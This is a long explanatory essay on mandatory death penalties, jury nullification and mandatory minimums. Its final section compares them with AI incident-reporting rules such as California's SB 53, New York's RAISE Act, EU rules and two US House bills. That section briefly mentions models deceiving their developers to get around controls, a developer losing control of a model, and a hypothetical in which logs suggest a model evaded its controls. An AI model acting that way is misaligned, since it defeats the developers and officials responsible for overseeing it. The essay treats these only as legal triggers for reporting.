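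The list is consistent with displaced discretion, but an advocate compiled it selectively. It does not show how many defendants refused a plea or never got an offer, or how strong the evidence was. A prosecutor who accepts a plea to simple assault in a rape case may be trying to spare the defendant's life, or may doubt that a jury would convict.

Jurors had a choice too, and in *State v. Britt* (1974) the state's supreme court allowed defence lawyers to tell them that death would follow a capital conviction. The clearest suggestion of an acquittal for mercy comes from a December 1973 *New York Times* column by Tom Wicker. A jury acquitted a man who had allegedly broken into an occupied house at night and stolen about $10 worth of food, which was first-degree burglary and therefore a capital crime. Wicker wrote that the jurors were "perhaps influenced" by the alternative, but he did not report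 what any juror believed.

### Furman's objection and the states' replies

Under the laws that *Furman* struck down, a jury that had convicted someone of a capital crime could choose death or a lesser sentence without applying any standard. It gave no reasons, and no court reviewed the choice. Two people could receive different sentences for the same kind of murder, and nobody could find out why. Poulos argues that Americans had tolerated this while death was the normal sentence and life imprisonment an occasional act of mercy. By the 1960s death had become the exception, which raised the question of why juries had chosen these few people for it.

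The five justices in the majority each wrote an opinion that none of the others joined, so states had to guess what would satisfy them. Later opinions treat the lack of sentencing standards as the central defect, but such standards looked hard to write. A year before *Furman*, in *McGautha*, the Court had upheld unguided discretion against a different constitutional challenge, saying that defining in advance which killers deserved death appeared to be "beyond present human ability".

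Legislatures could therefore guide the jury's choice or abolish it. Poulos counts 35 states that passed new death penalty laws between *Furman* and July 1976, 22 of which made death mandatory for at least some crimes. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Woodson*, counted ten mandatory states. He relied on a pamphlet from June 1974, two years earlier, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Why the Court struck down mandatory death

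The Court struck down Louisiana's mandatory death penalty law in *Roberts* on the same day as North Carolina's in *Woodson*. In both cases, Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote a plurality opinion, which announced the result without a majority agreeing on the reasons. Justices Brennan and Marshall supplied the other two votes because they considered every death sentence unconstitutional.

The plurality in *Woodson* first argued that legislatures and juries had shown that American society rejected automatic death sentences. It also held that death differs in kind from prison, so whoever imposes it must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. According to the prosecution's own evidence, James Woodson had been drinking heavily, Luby Waxton had struck him and threatened to kill him to make him come on the robbery, and Woodson had stayed in the car as a lookout.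 Under North Carolina's law, none of this could affect his sentence once the jury convicted him of first-degree murder.

North Carolina claimed to have cured the defect identified in *Furman* by taking sentencing away from the jury. The US Supreme Court plurality replied that the state had "simply papered over the problem of unguided and unchecked jury discretion". It reasoned that many jurors would still consider the death sentence when deciding on guilt, with no standards to guide them and no court able to review the result. Whether a murderer lived would therefore depend on his jury's "willingness to act lawlessly".

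On this view, the mandatory law had moved discretion from the sentence to the verdict, where it was harder to see because a jury that returns a false verdict has to conceal what it is doing. An open choice of sentence can at least be guided by instructions and reviewed on appeal.

#### Louisiana's compulsory options

Louisiana had tried to limit the problem by defining first-degree murder narrowly, as five kinds of intentional killing, such as killing a police officer on duty or killing someone during an armed robbery. But judges had to let every jury in a first-degree murder case choose second-degree murder or manslaughter instead, even if no evidence supported those verdicts. A jury that chose either one permanently acquitted the defendant of first-degree murder.

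Judges also told jurors to convict of first-degree murder if the evidence warranted it, so a juror could use the extra verdicts for mercy only by disobeying that instruction. The plurality in *Roberts* wrote that the procedure "plainly invites the jurors to disregard their oaths". It thought this capricious, because defendants facing the same evidence could live or die depending on whether their jurors followed the instruction.

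The *Hesper* judge had done nearly the opposite by steering jurors away from manslaughter. Neither arrangement let a jury return a truthful verdict of murder and still spare the defendant's life. The federal law of 1897 allowed this, as did Louisiana's law before 1973, which included a verdict of "guilty without capital punishment".

### Counts and assertions

The *Woodson* plurality described a "general agreement" that American juries had persistently refused to convict many defendants of first-degree murder when the death sentence was automatic. There was such agreement, but few figures support the claim.

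| Place and period | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia, July 1953 to February 1960 | Juries convicted of first-degree murder in 12 of 60 trials on that charge | Count |
| North Carolina, 1973–74 | Three first-degree burglary convictions in a year, against 33 to 47 a year in 1952–54 | Count |
| Massachusetts and Connecticut, before 1951 | Juries used second-degree murder verdicts "for many years" to avoid the death penalty | Assertion |
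| North Carolina, 1949 | Juries "quite frequently" refused to convict | Assertion |
| United States, nineteenth century | Journalists, statesmen and jurists said that jurors often would not convict plainly guilty men | Assertions |
| States with discretionary death penalties | Juries generally imposed death on fewer than 20 percent of people convicted of capital murder | Count of sentences after conviction |

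The District of Columbia kept a mandatory death penalty for first-degree murder until 1962, later than almost anywhere else. In 1961, Senator Keating presented a Senate subcommittee with trial figures compiled by a former US attorney for the District. Juries had convicted on the full charge in only a fifth of first-degree murder trials, well below the average conviction rate for other crimes. Keating attributed this to the penalty.

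This is the best American figure in the *Woodson* opinion, but it is hard to interpret. It does not separate the other 48 trials into acquittals, lesser verdicts and hung juries. Premeditation is also difficult to prove, so juries might convict of first-degree murder less often than of theft whatever the sentence. A comparison with the same courts after 1962, when the District's juries could choose life imprisonment, would be more useful, but the plurality gave no figure for those years.

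North Carolina's burglary figures do allow a comparison between a discretionary penalty and a mandatory one. Convictions fell from about forty to three. Greenberg and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to prosecutors, who they say avoided charging a crime that now carried a mandatory death sentence. However, the state stopped publishing separate figures for first-degree burglary in 1955, so convictions could have fallen at any time in the next 18 years, for reasons unrelated to *Waddell*. The drop is large enough that the mandatory penalty probably explains some of it, but the figures are little help in judging how juries behaved because they don't include the number of trials.

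Counts from discretionary states are more plentiful, but they do not measure jury nullification, because they cover only defendants who had already been found guilty. The *Woodson* plurality quoted Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), which reports that juries with a choice do not impose death "with any great frequency" even for first-degree murder. *Aikens v. California Brief for Petitioner* (Greenberg, Nabrit and colleagues, 1971) includes an appendix on the proportion of people convicted of capital crimes who were sentenced to death. These figures show that jurors often thought death the wrong sentence for a murderer, which would give them a motive to nullify under a mandatory law, but not how often jurors with that motive acted on it.

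Most of the remaining evidence is testimony. The plurality took its account of nineteenth-century opinion from Mackey's *The Inutility of Mandatory Capital Punishment* (1974). The 1973 Pennsylvania report, which reviewed the earlier literature, conceded that some of its data were weak but found the uniformity of the conclusions "impressive". Writers for and against the death penalty agreed, as did writers in 1892 and in the 1950s and 1960s. The supporters' testimony carries some weight because they had little reason to invent a story that made the death penalty look unworkable. But later writers may have been repeating earlier ones, as Poulos suspects they did about Tennessee.

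### Juries that convicted anyway

Juries did send people to death row under mandatory death penalty laws. Woodson's jury convicted him although he said Waxton had coerced him. In *Roberts*, the jury convicted the defendant of first-degree murder for shooting a petrol station attendant during a robbery, although it could have chosen second-degree murder or manslaughter even without evidence for either.

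Jesse Fowler, for whom Greenberg and his colleagues wrote their 1975 brief, seemed to have a better chance of mercy than either man. In July 1973 he shot a friend, John Griffin, who had broken his nose in a fight earlier that day. Several witnesses had heard Griffin ask for a pistol after the fight, and Fowler claimed self-defence. The judge told the jury it could convict him of second-degree murder or manslaughter, or acquit him, but it found him guilty of first-degree murder.

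These cases cannot show how often juries convicted, because only defendants who had been convicted could appeal a death sentence. They do show that defendants could not count on a jury being reluctant to convict. The *Woodson* plurality accepted this and expected mandatory laws to increase the total number of death sentences, even though some juries would evade them.

Restricting a jury's options can also work against the defendant. Alabama barred juries in capital cases from convicting on a lesser charge, and it argued that jurors who believed the death sentence was mandatory would be more likely to acquit when in doubt. In *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lack of a middle option increased the risk of an unwarranted conviction. Jurors who are sure that a defendant did something terrible, but doubt one element of the capital crime, may convict him rather than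 let him go free.

### Rehnquist's dissent

Justice Rehnquist denied that any of this history proved a public rejection of mandatory death for murder. Nineteenth-century legislatures had removed the death penalty from crimes such as burglary, he wrote, but that was no evidence of their attitude to first-degree murder. He argued that two groups had supported the move to discretion for opposite reasons. Opponents of the death penalty accepted it as a step toward abolition. Others had no objection to mandatory death as such, but were angry that guilty people were going free and expected discretion to produce more convictions.

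He was equally sceptical of the evidence from juries. A capital verdict had to be unanimous, so one juror could prevent a conviction that the other eleven wanted. Refusals to convict might therefore reflect a few "maverick juries or jurors". He also asked why so many states had enacted mandatory death sentences after *Furman* if society had truly turned against them.

The plurality answered that an acquittal also needs all twelve votes. Courts had regularly kept people with moral objections to the death penalty off capital juries, which makes it harder to blame the refusals on a few abolitionists. When juries were free to choose the sentence, they spared most first-degree murderers. Many legislatures that passed the new mandatory laws believed *Furman* had left them with a mandatory death penalty or none, so passing them showed only that they wanted to keep the death penalty in some form.

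The reply about unanimity is strong for acquittals but weaker for other outcomes, because one juror can hang a jury and a determined minority can bargain the rest down to second-degree murder. The District of Columbia figures do not separate these outcomes, so they cannot show how widespread the reluctance was.

Rehnquist disagreed with the plurality about the Constitution, however, and did not deny that mandatory death sentences had led some juries to let guilty people go. His account of the reformers depends on this, because people who wanted discretion in order to get more convictions must have believed that the automatic penalty was preventing convictions. If he was right that a few jurors were responsible, a mandatory penalty could fail even when most of the people applying it were willing to enforce it, as long as each of them had a veto.

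## Is it the severity of a penalty or its fixedness that changes verdicts?

Both sides in *Woodson* accepted that automatic death sentences had led some juries to let guilty people go. They did not need to decide whether those jurors objected to the death penalty itself or to the lack of an alternative. The historical record alone cannot settle this, because the penalty was both extreme and mandatory. An English jury that undervalued a stolen roll of cloth may have thought hanging too harsh for any thief, or only for the one on trial.

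The reforms do not cleanly separate severity from fixedness either. Bindler and Hjalmarsson measured the effect of a change in severity, and hardly anyone counted American verdicts before and after juries gained a choice of sentence. Other evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors and from mandatory prison sentences, which are fixed but less severe than death.

### The juror's threshold

A juror can make two mistakes: convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Let W be the harm the juror sees in a wrongful conviction and A the harm in a wrongful acquittal. If the juror puts the probability of guilt at p, convicting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, because it is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent. Acquitting has an expected harm of p × A. Convicting therefore does less expected harm when

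p > W / (W + A)

Suppose a juror thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The juror should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 9/10, or 0.90, which is one way to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt". If the legislature replaces prison with the death penalty, the same juror might think a wrongful conviction is 18 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 18/19, or about 0.95. If the juror is 93 percent sure the defendant is guilty, he or she would convict when the penalty is prison and acquit when it is death.

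That acquittal is not jury nullification, because the juror still has a doubt and is following the instruction to acquit on it. The penalty has only changed how small a doubt is enough. The threshold stays below 1 as long as the juror sees some harm in freeing a guilty person, so in this simple model a juror who is certain of guilt always convicts, however severe the penalty.

Jury nullification needs a separate condition, which is that conviction seems worse than acquittal even when guilt is certain. To include it, let H be the harm the juror sees in imposing this penalty on a guilty person. The expected harm of convicting is now (1 − p) × W + p × H. As long as H is smaller than A, the threshold becomes

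p > W / (W + A − H)

If W is 9, A is 1 and H is 0.5, the threshold is 9/9.5, or about 0.95 again. So a moderate dislike of the penalty can have the same effect as a doubled fear of convicting an innocent person, and an observer could not tell from the verdict which of them the juror felt. Once H is larger than A, no amount of evidence is enough to convict, and an acquittal by a juror who is sure of guilt is jury nullification.

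A lesser verdict gives the juror a third option. Suppose Ann and Ben are both certain a defendant committed murder. Both put the harm of acquitting him at 1 and the harm of convicting him of manslaughter at 0.3. Ann puts the harm of a death sentence at 0.8, and Ben puts it at 1.2. Both will choose manslaughter if it is available. If the judge rules it out, Ann will convict the defendant of murder and Ben will acquit him. Removing the middle verdict can therefore increase both acquittals and murder convictions. This is why the same restriction could tempt a merciful juror on the *Hesper* jury to acquit, while the Supreme Court in *Beck* worried that it might lead to unwarranted convictions.

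In this model, the severity of a penalty affects W and H directly. Fixedness matters because it determines which penalty jurors consider. If jurors can choose life imprisonment, they only need to weigh the sentence they would actually choose. If the judge chooses, jurors have to guess, and H is something like an average over the sentences the judge might impose. A law that always imposed one day in jail would be completely fixed but would give most jurors little reason to acquit.

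A severe penalty does not always raise the threshold, either. If the crime is so grave that the juror also sees far more harm in acquitting a guilty person, A rises along with W and the threshold may not change. Hanging is equally severe for a sheep thief and a murderer, but most jurors would worry much less about freeing the thief. The model therefore predicts that juries will resist penalties that are out of proportion to the crime, not every severe penalty.

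Few jurors do this arithmetic. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated in *Jury Decision Making*, and note that probability models poorly match how jurors describe their own thinking. In the most widely used account, jurors try to assemble the evidence into a coherent story. A juror who dreads a hanging might find it easier to believe a story in which the defendant is innocent.

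### Can a harsher penalty deter less?

Harsher penalties may deter less crime than a legislature expects if they lead to fewer convictions. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that when courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Earlier economic models had treated the size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it as separate choices for the government, which made it look efficient to monitor rarely and impose the maximum penalty on everyone caught. Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence, because imposing the maximum for every offence could encourage crime.

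A harsher penalty can deter more people even if it leads to fewer convictions. Suppose offenders have a 50 percent chance of conviction and a fine of £1,000, so they pay £500 on average. If the government doubles the fine to £2,000 and the chance of conviction falls to 30 percent, the average payment rises to £600, and the larger fine should still deter more people. If the chance falls to 20 percent, the average drops to £400. A penalty that offenders find twice as bad weakens deterrence only if it cuts the chance of conviction by more than half.

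The Old Bailey verdicts do not show a change that large. For property crimes, ending the death penalty raised convictions on the original charge by 21 percent, and most thieves would have thought hanging more than a fifth worse than transportation. But offenders also escaped punishment when nobody prosecuted them, which the bankers who petitioned Parliament in 1830 complained about too. The total effect on deterrence could therefore have been greater than the effect through verdicts alone. Hjalmarsson applied similar reasoning to the present in an interview with the American Economic Association, saying that making drug trafficking a capital offence might not deter anyone if the people running the criminal justice system thought the punishment disproportionate.

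### What mock jurors do

Experimenters can change the penalty in an imaginary case while keeping everything else the same. A real trial prompted some of the early experiments. During the Detroit riots of 1967, a white police officer, Ronald August, shot dead Auburey Pollard, a black 19-year-old, at the Algiers Motel. Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim and Decisions*, recount that the judge at August's trial allowed the jury only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder. Both the prosecution and the defence objected. The jury acquitted August, and many lawyers blamed the judge's instruction.

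The psychologist Neil Vidmar asked mock jurors to decide a similar shooting case with ambiguous evidence. When their only choices were first-degree murder and acquittal, 54 percent acquitted. When they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter, 8 percent acquitted, and convictions for first-degree murder fell from 46 percent to 8 percent. Ann and Ben would produce this pattern, and it may explain why neither side at August's trial wanted an all-or-nothing choice.

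In that comparison, both the number of verdicts and the mildest available penalty change. Vidmar found that acquittals rose with the severity of the mildest guilty verdict across all the choices he offered. Kaplan and Simon tested whether his results held for a different crime and for stronger and weaker evidence. They gave 307 white students at Wayne State University in Detroit a written account of a driver who had killed someone. The victim's race made little difference, so the figures below combine the cases with black and white victims.

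| Guilty verdicts available | Sentence | Students | Acquitted, all cases | Acquitted, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter only | 1–5 years | 84 | 49% | 0 of 18 |
| Second-degree murder only | 5–20 years | 77 | 61% | 4 of 19 |
| First-degree murder only | 25 years to life | 75 | 76% | 9 of 21 |
| All three | 1 year to life, depending on verdict | 71 | 44% | 1 of 15 |

When students had only one guilty verdict available, more of them acquitted as the sentence became more severe. In the strong-evidence version, the driver was drunk and had run a red light, yet nine of the 21 students whose only guilty option was first-degree murder acquitted him. Students who could choose among all three guilty verdicts could have imposed the same sentence, but far fewer acquitted, and only one of the 71 chose first-degree murder.

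The manslaughter-only group is the most useful for separating severity from fixedness. Those students had as little choice as those in the first-degree group, but their acquittal rate did not differ significantly from that of the students who had every option. This suggests that restricting the choice of verdicts does little to lower conviction rates when the penalty is mild.

The experiment has a serious flaw, however. It changed the name of the crime along with the sentence, and it gave the students no legal definitions. A student who would not call a drunk driver a first-degree murderer may have been right about the law and not influenced by the sentence.

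#### Changing only the penalty

Kerr (1978), in *Severity of prescribed penalty and mock jurors' verdicts*, tested the effect of severity more directly with 449 undergraduates. He compared reaching a verdict to running a statistical test, since a juror starts by assuming innocence and decides how strong the evidence must be to reject that assumption. The students convicted less often when the prescribed penalty was more severe, as the threshold model predicts, and they seemed to require more evidence of guilt.

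Kerr acknowledged that earlier experiments had given this prediction little support, and he blamed one failure on the scale jurors used for their answers. The scale could well matter because, on the threshold model, a harsher penalty can change a juror's verdict without changing how likely the defendant's guilt seems. Asking jurors how guilty he seems might therefore miss the effect.

Later experiments found no effect. Freedman and colleagues (1994) ran four experiments with penalties from a few years in prison to life, and mock jurors were no less likely to vote guilty when the penalty was heavier. The jurors' ratings of how harsh the sentences were suggested that they had understood them, so overlooking the penalty is unlikely to explain the result. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) cite Freedman and colleagues among the studies in which the seriousness of the offence made no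 difference to jurors' decisions.

These results count against the idea that any increase in severity makes jurors noticeably more reluctant to convict. They don't rule out a large effect of the death penalty, which Freedman's group did not test. The names of the crimes could also explain part of the disagreement with Kaplan and Simon, in which case the table above exaggerates the effect of the sentence.

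#### From students to juries

Most mock jurors in these experiments knew that nobody would go to prison, which can change the result in either direction. Wilson and Donnerstein, in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, compared people who thought their judgments would have real consequences with people who knew the case was hypothetical. In one experiment, the attractiveness of the defendant's character affected only the hypothetical judgments of guilt. Mock jurors may therefore respond to things that real jurors would ignore. They may also be less troubled by a life sentence because they know nobody will serve it.

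A penalty's effect on individual votes can also understate its effect on jury verdicts. The verdict that most jurors favour on the first ballot becomes the final verdict more than 90 percent of the time, according to research that Devine and colleagues describe. If twelve jurors each independently have a 60 percent chance of initially favouring conviction, at least seven will favour it about 67 percent of the time. If a harsher penalty cuts each juror's chance to 40 percent, that figure falls to about 16 percent. A 20-point drop in individual votes therefore produces a drop of about 50 points in first-ballot majorities for conviction. When nearly every juror already agrees, the effect on majorities is instead smaller than the effect on individual votes.

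The evidence in the case usually matters more than the penalty. Devine and colleagues found that the available verdicts and sentences had consistent effects on juries, but they called the strength of the evidence the main influence on criminal verdicts in most circumstances. In most of the studies they reviewed, conviction rates were 24 to 70 percentage points higher when the evidence was strong than when it was weak. In Kaplan and Simon's experiment, 94 percent of students acquitted when the evidence was weak, which left almost no room for the penalty to affect their verdicts.

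### Prosecutors and mandatory prison sentences

Modern mandatory penalties are usually *mandatory minimums*, prison terms that the judge may not go below. A *three-strikes law* imposes a long sentence on people convicted of a serious crime for the third time, and some also increase the penalty for a second conviction. Prosecutors know the mandatory penalty before a case reaches a jury and can often avoid it by charging a different crime.

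Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, studied people arrested for felonies in several American states that passed three-strikes laws in the 1990s. Prosecutors became significantly more likely to reduce the charge to a misdemeanour when a conviction for the original felony would have led to a three-strikes sentence. An analyst who ignores these reductions can overstate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30 percent.

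This is better evidence of displaced discretion than the list of plea bargains from Wake County, because Bjerk looked for a systematic change in charging across several states. Even when a defendant remains eligible for a mandatory minimum, the judge may have to impose it only if the prosecutor decides to apply it. Ulmer, Kurlychek and Kramer (2007), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and the Imposition of Mandatory Minimum Sentences*, analysed that decision for drug offenders and repeat offenders.

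Bjerk found that prosecutors reduced more charges when the potential penalty was higher, but thinking the penalty too harsh is only one possible reason. Someone facing decades in prison has little reason to plead guilty to the full charge, so the prosecutor may offer a misdemeanour to avoid a trial. The prosecutor may also reduce the charge because the case is weak.

Prosecutors also use tougher laws to obtain longer sentences. Kessler and Piehl found that when the penalty for one crime increased, sentences also rose for other crimes that shared some of its legal elements. They thought neither society's norms nor those of the justice system could explain this, and concluded that prosecutors were using their discretion to maximise punishment. This could happen through plea bargaining, if a defendant accepts a longer sentence for a related offence to avoid the new penalty. Legislators who want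 longer sentences may therefore get some even when prosecutors do not apply the mandatory penalty.

One objection to the phrase "displaced discretion" is that mandatory minimums do not increase prosecutors' discretion. Department of Justice Canada's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties*, a review of the research, attributes this argument to Baylson, who says that prosecutors could always choose among charges and that the minimum merely "adds teeth" to their choice. He is right that this power is not new, but a judge could previously correct a charge that seemed too heavy by giving a light sentence. A mandatory minimum prevents that, so the prosecutor's choice of charge now determines much of the sentence that the judge used to decide.

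*Mostly Unintended Effects of Mandatory Penalties* (Tonry, 2009) reviews two centuries of research and concludes that mandatory penalties lead judges, juries and prosecutors to circumvent them. It finds no credible evidence that these penalties deter crime significantly. Tonry's later survey, *Mandatory Penalties*, also covers Australia, Canada, England and Wales, and South Africa. Penalties there are much less harsh than in the United States and less studied, but he calls the findings "indistinguishable". This suggests that officials work around fixed penalties even when they are not extreme, though it does not establish that they do so equally often when the penalty is mild.

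### Taking away the choice

The nearest thing to a real-world test of fixedness comes from Delhi, where the same judge decides both guilt and sentence in rape cases, without a jury. From 1983, Indian law set a minimum sentence for rape but let judges go below it for "adequate and special reasons", as Law and Other Things' *Feminists and Rape Law Reform* explains. The Criminal Law Amendment Act of 2013 removed that exception. The ordinary minimum stayed at seven years, so the main change for a lenient judge was losing the power to go below it.

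The legal researcher Dash examined 1,635 judgments from 2013 to 2018. Judges convicted in 16.1 percent of the 726 cases under the old law but only 5.7 percent of the 909 under the new one. Courts kept applying the old law to offences committed before the new one took effect, so conviction rates under the two laws can be compared within the same year. Law and Other Things' *Rape adjudication in India in the aftermath of Criminal Law Amendment Act* gives the yearly figures. In 2014, judges convicted in 36 of 211 old-law cases (17 percent) and 10 of 142 new-law cases (7 percent). In 2015, the rates were 14 percent and 5 percent. A change in judges' general attitude to rape from one year to the next cannot explain a gap within the same year.

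However, the cases may have been different. The 2013 Act also widened the definition of rape and raised the age of consent from 16 to 18, so some of the new cases concerned conduct that the old law had not covered. The old-law cases still open in 2014 had also been going on longer, and their complainants may have been unusually determined. Dash attributes the fall in convictions to the loss of discretion together with the high minimum sentence. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap these two factors caused.

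The evidence is stronger for severity. Old Bailey juries convicted more often when transportation stopped, even though many of those defendants had never faced a mandatory death sentence. Fixedness probably adds to the effect because no one can spare the people for whom a severe penalty seems wrong. Its contribution is hard to measure separately because removing the power to be lenient usually also makes the average sentence harsher. In the Delhi cases, for instance, a judge who would once have imposed four years had to impose at least seven or acquit.

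People might also dislike losing the choice itself, whatever sentence results. *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts* (Kaplan and Krupa, 1986) offers a hint of this. In the experiment, 215 psychology students judged a fellow student accused of cheating in an exam. Some would choose the punishment themselves, while others could only recommend one to an authority. The range of punishments was either mild to moderate or moderate to severe. Some students also believed their decision would really count.

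Votes to convict were lowest when the punishment was severe, an authority controlled it and the students thought the case was real. Students who controlled the punishment chose harsher punishments than the other students recommended, so a wish to be lenient does not easily explain this result. The students may have distrusted the authority, or felt more comfortable convicting someone when they knew what the punishment would be. Neither explanation fits a mandatory penalty well, because everyone can foresee the penalty and no one controls it.

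## Which AI rules fix the consequence in advance?

Once a jury had convicted a sailor of murder on the high seas, nobody in the courtroom could choose a punishment other than death. An AI rule is fully comparable only if it removes choice in the same way. Four questions help to test this: what triggers the rule, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what must then follow, and who may choose something else.

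After an incident, most of the AI rules in force or under discussion in December 2026 mainly require a report. Officials then decide what happens to the developer or its model, and can often choose to do nothing. None of the rules below would automatically take a model offline after an incident.

### Where each rule stands

Three US states have approved laws on reporting critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes RAISE as quite similar to SB 53 apart from its faster reporting and more detailed safety plans. Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SB 315 has much in common with the other two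 laws but also requires outside evaluation of models.

The EU AI Act has separate incident rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must find another way to show that it complies. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start that month too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

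Two bills reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department oversee frontier developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the first bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The second was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

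The FRONTIER Act could also displace the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws and displace only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

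California may also tighten its own rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November from the Governor of California, summarises recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts. The recommendations are not yet law.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides it has occurred | What must follow | What officials may choose |
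|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Whether to act on the report; the fine for not reporting, up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Developer | Report within 72 hours | Whether to act on the report; the fine, up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
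| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Developer | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether to ask for restrictions or a recall |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider of the system | Report within 2 to 15 days; authorities take "appropriate measures" within 7 days | Which measures to take |
| FRONTIER Act, reports | Critical safety incident | Developer | Report within 72 hours | Whether to act on the report; the fine for not reporting, up to $1 million a day |
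| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Nothing | Whether to suspend or restrict the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | Company, for reports; Secretary of Homeland Security, for orders | Report within 15 days | Whether to order a slowdown, a shutdown or something else |
| California recommendations | Emergency | The state | Nothing | Whether to order an immediate shutdown |

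### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which Kodama and Chen summarise:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls, other than in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

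US state bills set high thresholds for a catastrophe, which CSIS puts at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. So if a model helped a user break into a hospital's computer network, the developer would probably not have to report it in California unless the attack killed dozens of people or caused enormous losses. Under the EU Code of Practice, the same break-in might well count as a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which a developer must report within two days.

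The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same four categories as SB 53, but it drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

The two laws' reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find logs on Monday suggesting that a model evaded its controls, and managers take until Friday of the following week to conclude that it did. A California developer could argue that its 15 days began with the managers' conclusion. That argument would be much harder to make under the FRONTIER Act, because the logs alone might be enough to start the 72 hours.

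In both cases the developer is the first fact-finder. According to the text of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces, a report must include the reasons an incident qualifies, but the reporting section does not require a developer to explain why it decided another incident did not qualify. In that way an unreported incident is like an acquittal, for which a jury gives no reasons. But members of the public can also report an incident to the state, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a serious danger, whereas nobody outside the jury room could do the equivalent after an acquittal.

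### What follows a report

The reporting section of California's SB 53 sets no fine, suspension or other penalty for having an incident. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer. It may then pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

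If a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, fails to report an incident, it "shall be subject to" a civil penalty for each violation. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million and no minimum. Although the wording sounds mandatory, the penalty is closer to a sentencing range than to a fixed sentence. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this penalty does not apply to them.

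The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure with a higher maximum penalty. The Commerce Department would have to review each developer's report. It could require the very largest developers to undergo a new outside assessment, but would not have to. A developer of any size that failed to report could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day delay could cost up to $30 million.

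For general-purpose models, the EU also leaves the response to officials. Signatories to the Code of Practice must send follow-up reports at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days afterward. The reports must identify the root cause and describe any corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not fix any of these responses as the consequence of a particular incident.

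A developer can still fear a discretionary consequence if it expects officials to suspend its model after most serious reports. In that case, the comparison with juries is about the severity of the likely response rather than the loss of choice.

### Would the Kill Switch Act require a shutdown?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu posted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether to issue an order after a serious incident and what to put in it. A shutdown would not be compulsory, although headlines about the bill can give that impression. The bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to have the technical ability to shut down their systems. If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary "may order" the company to take proportionate action, which "may include" a shutdown.

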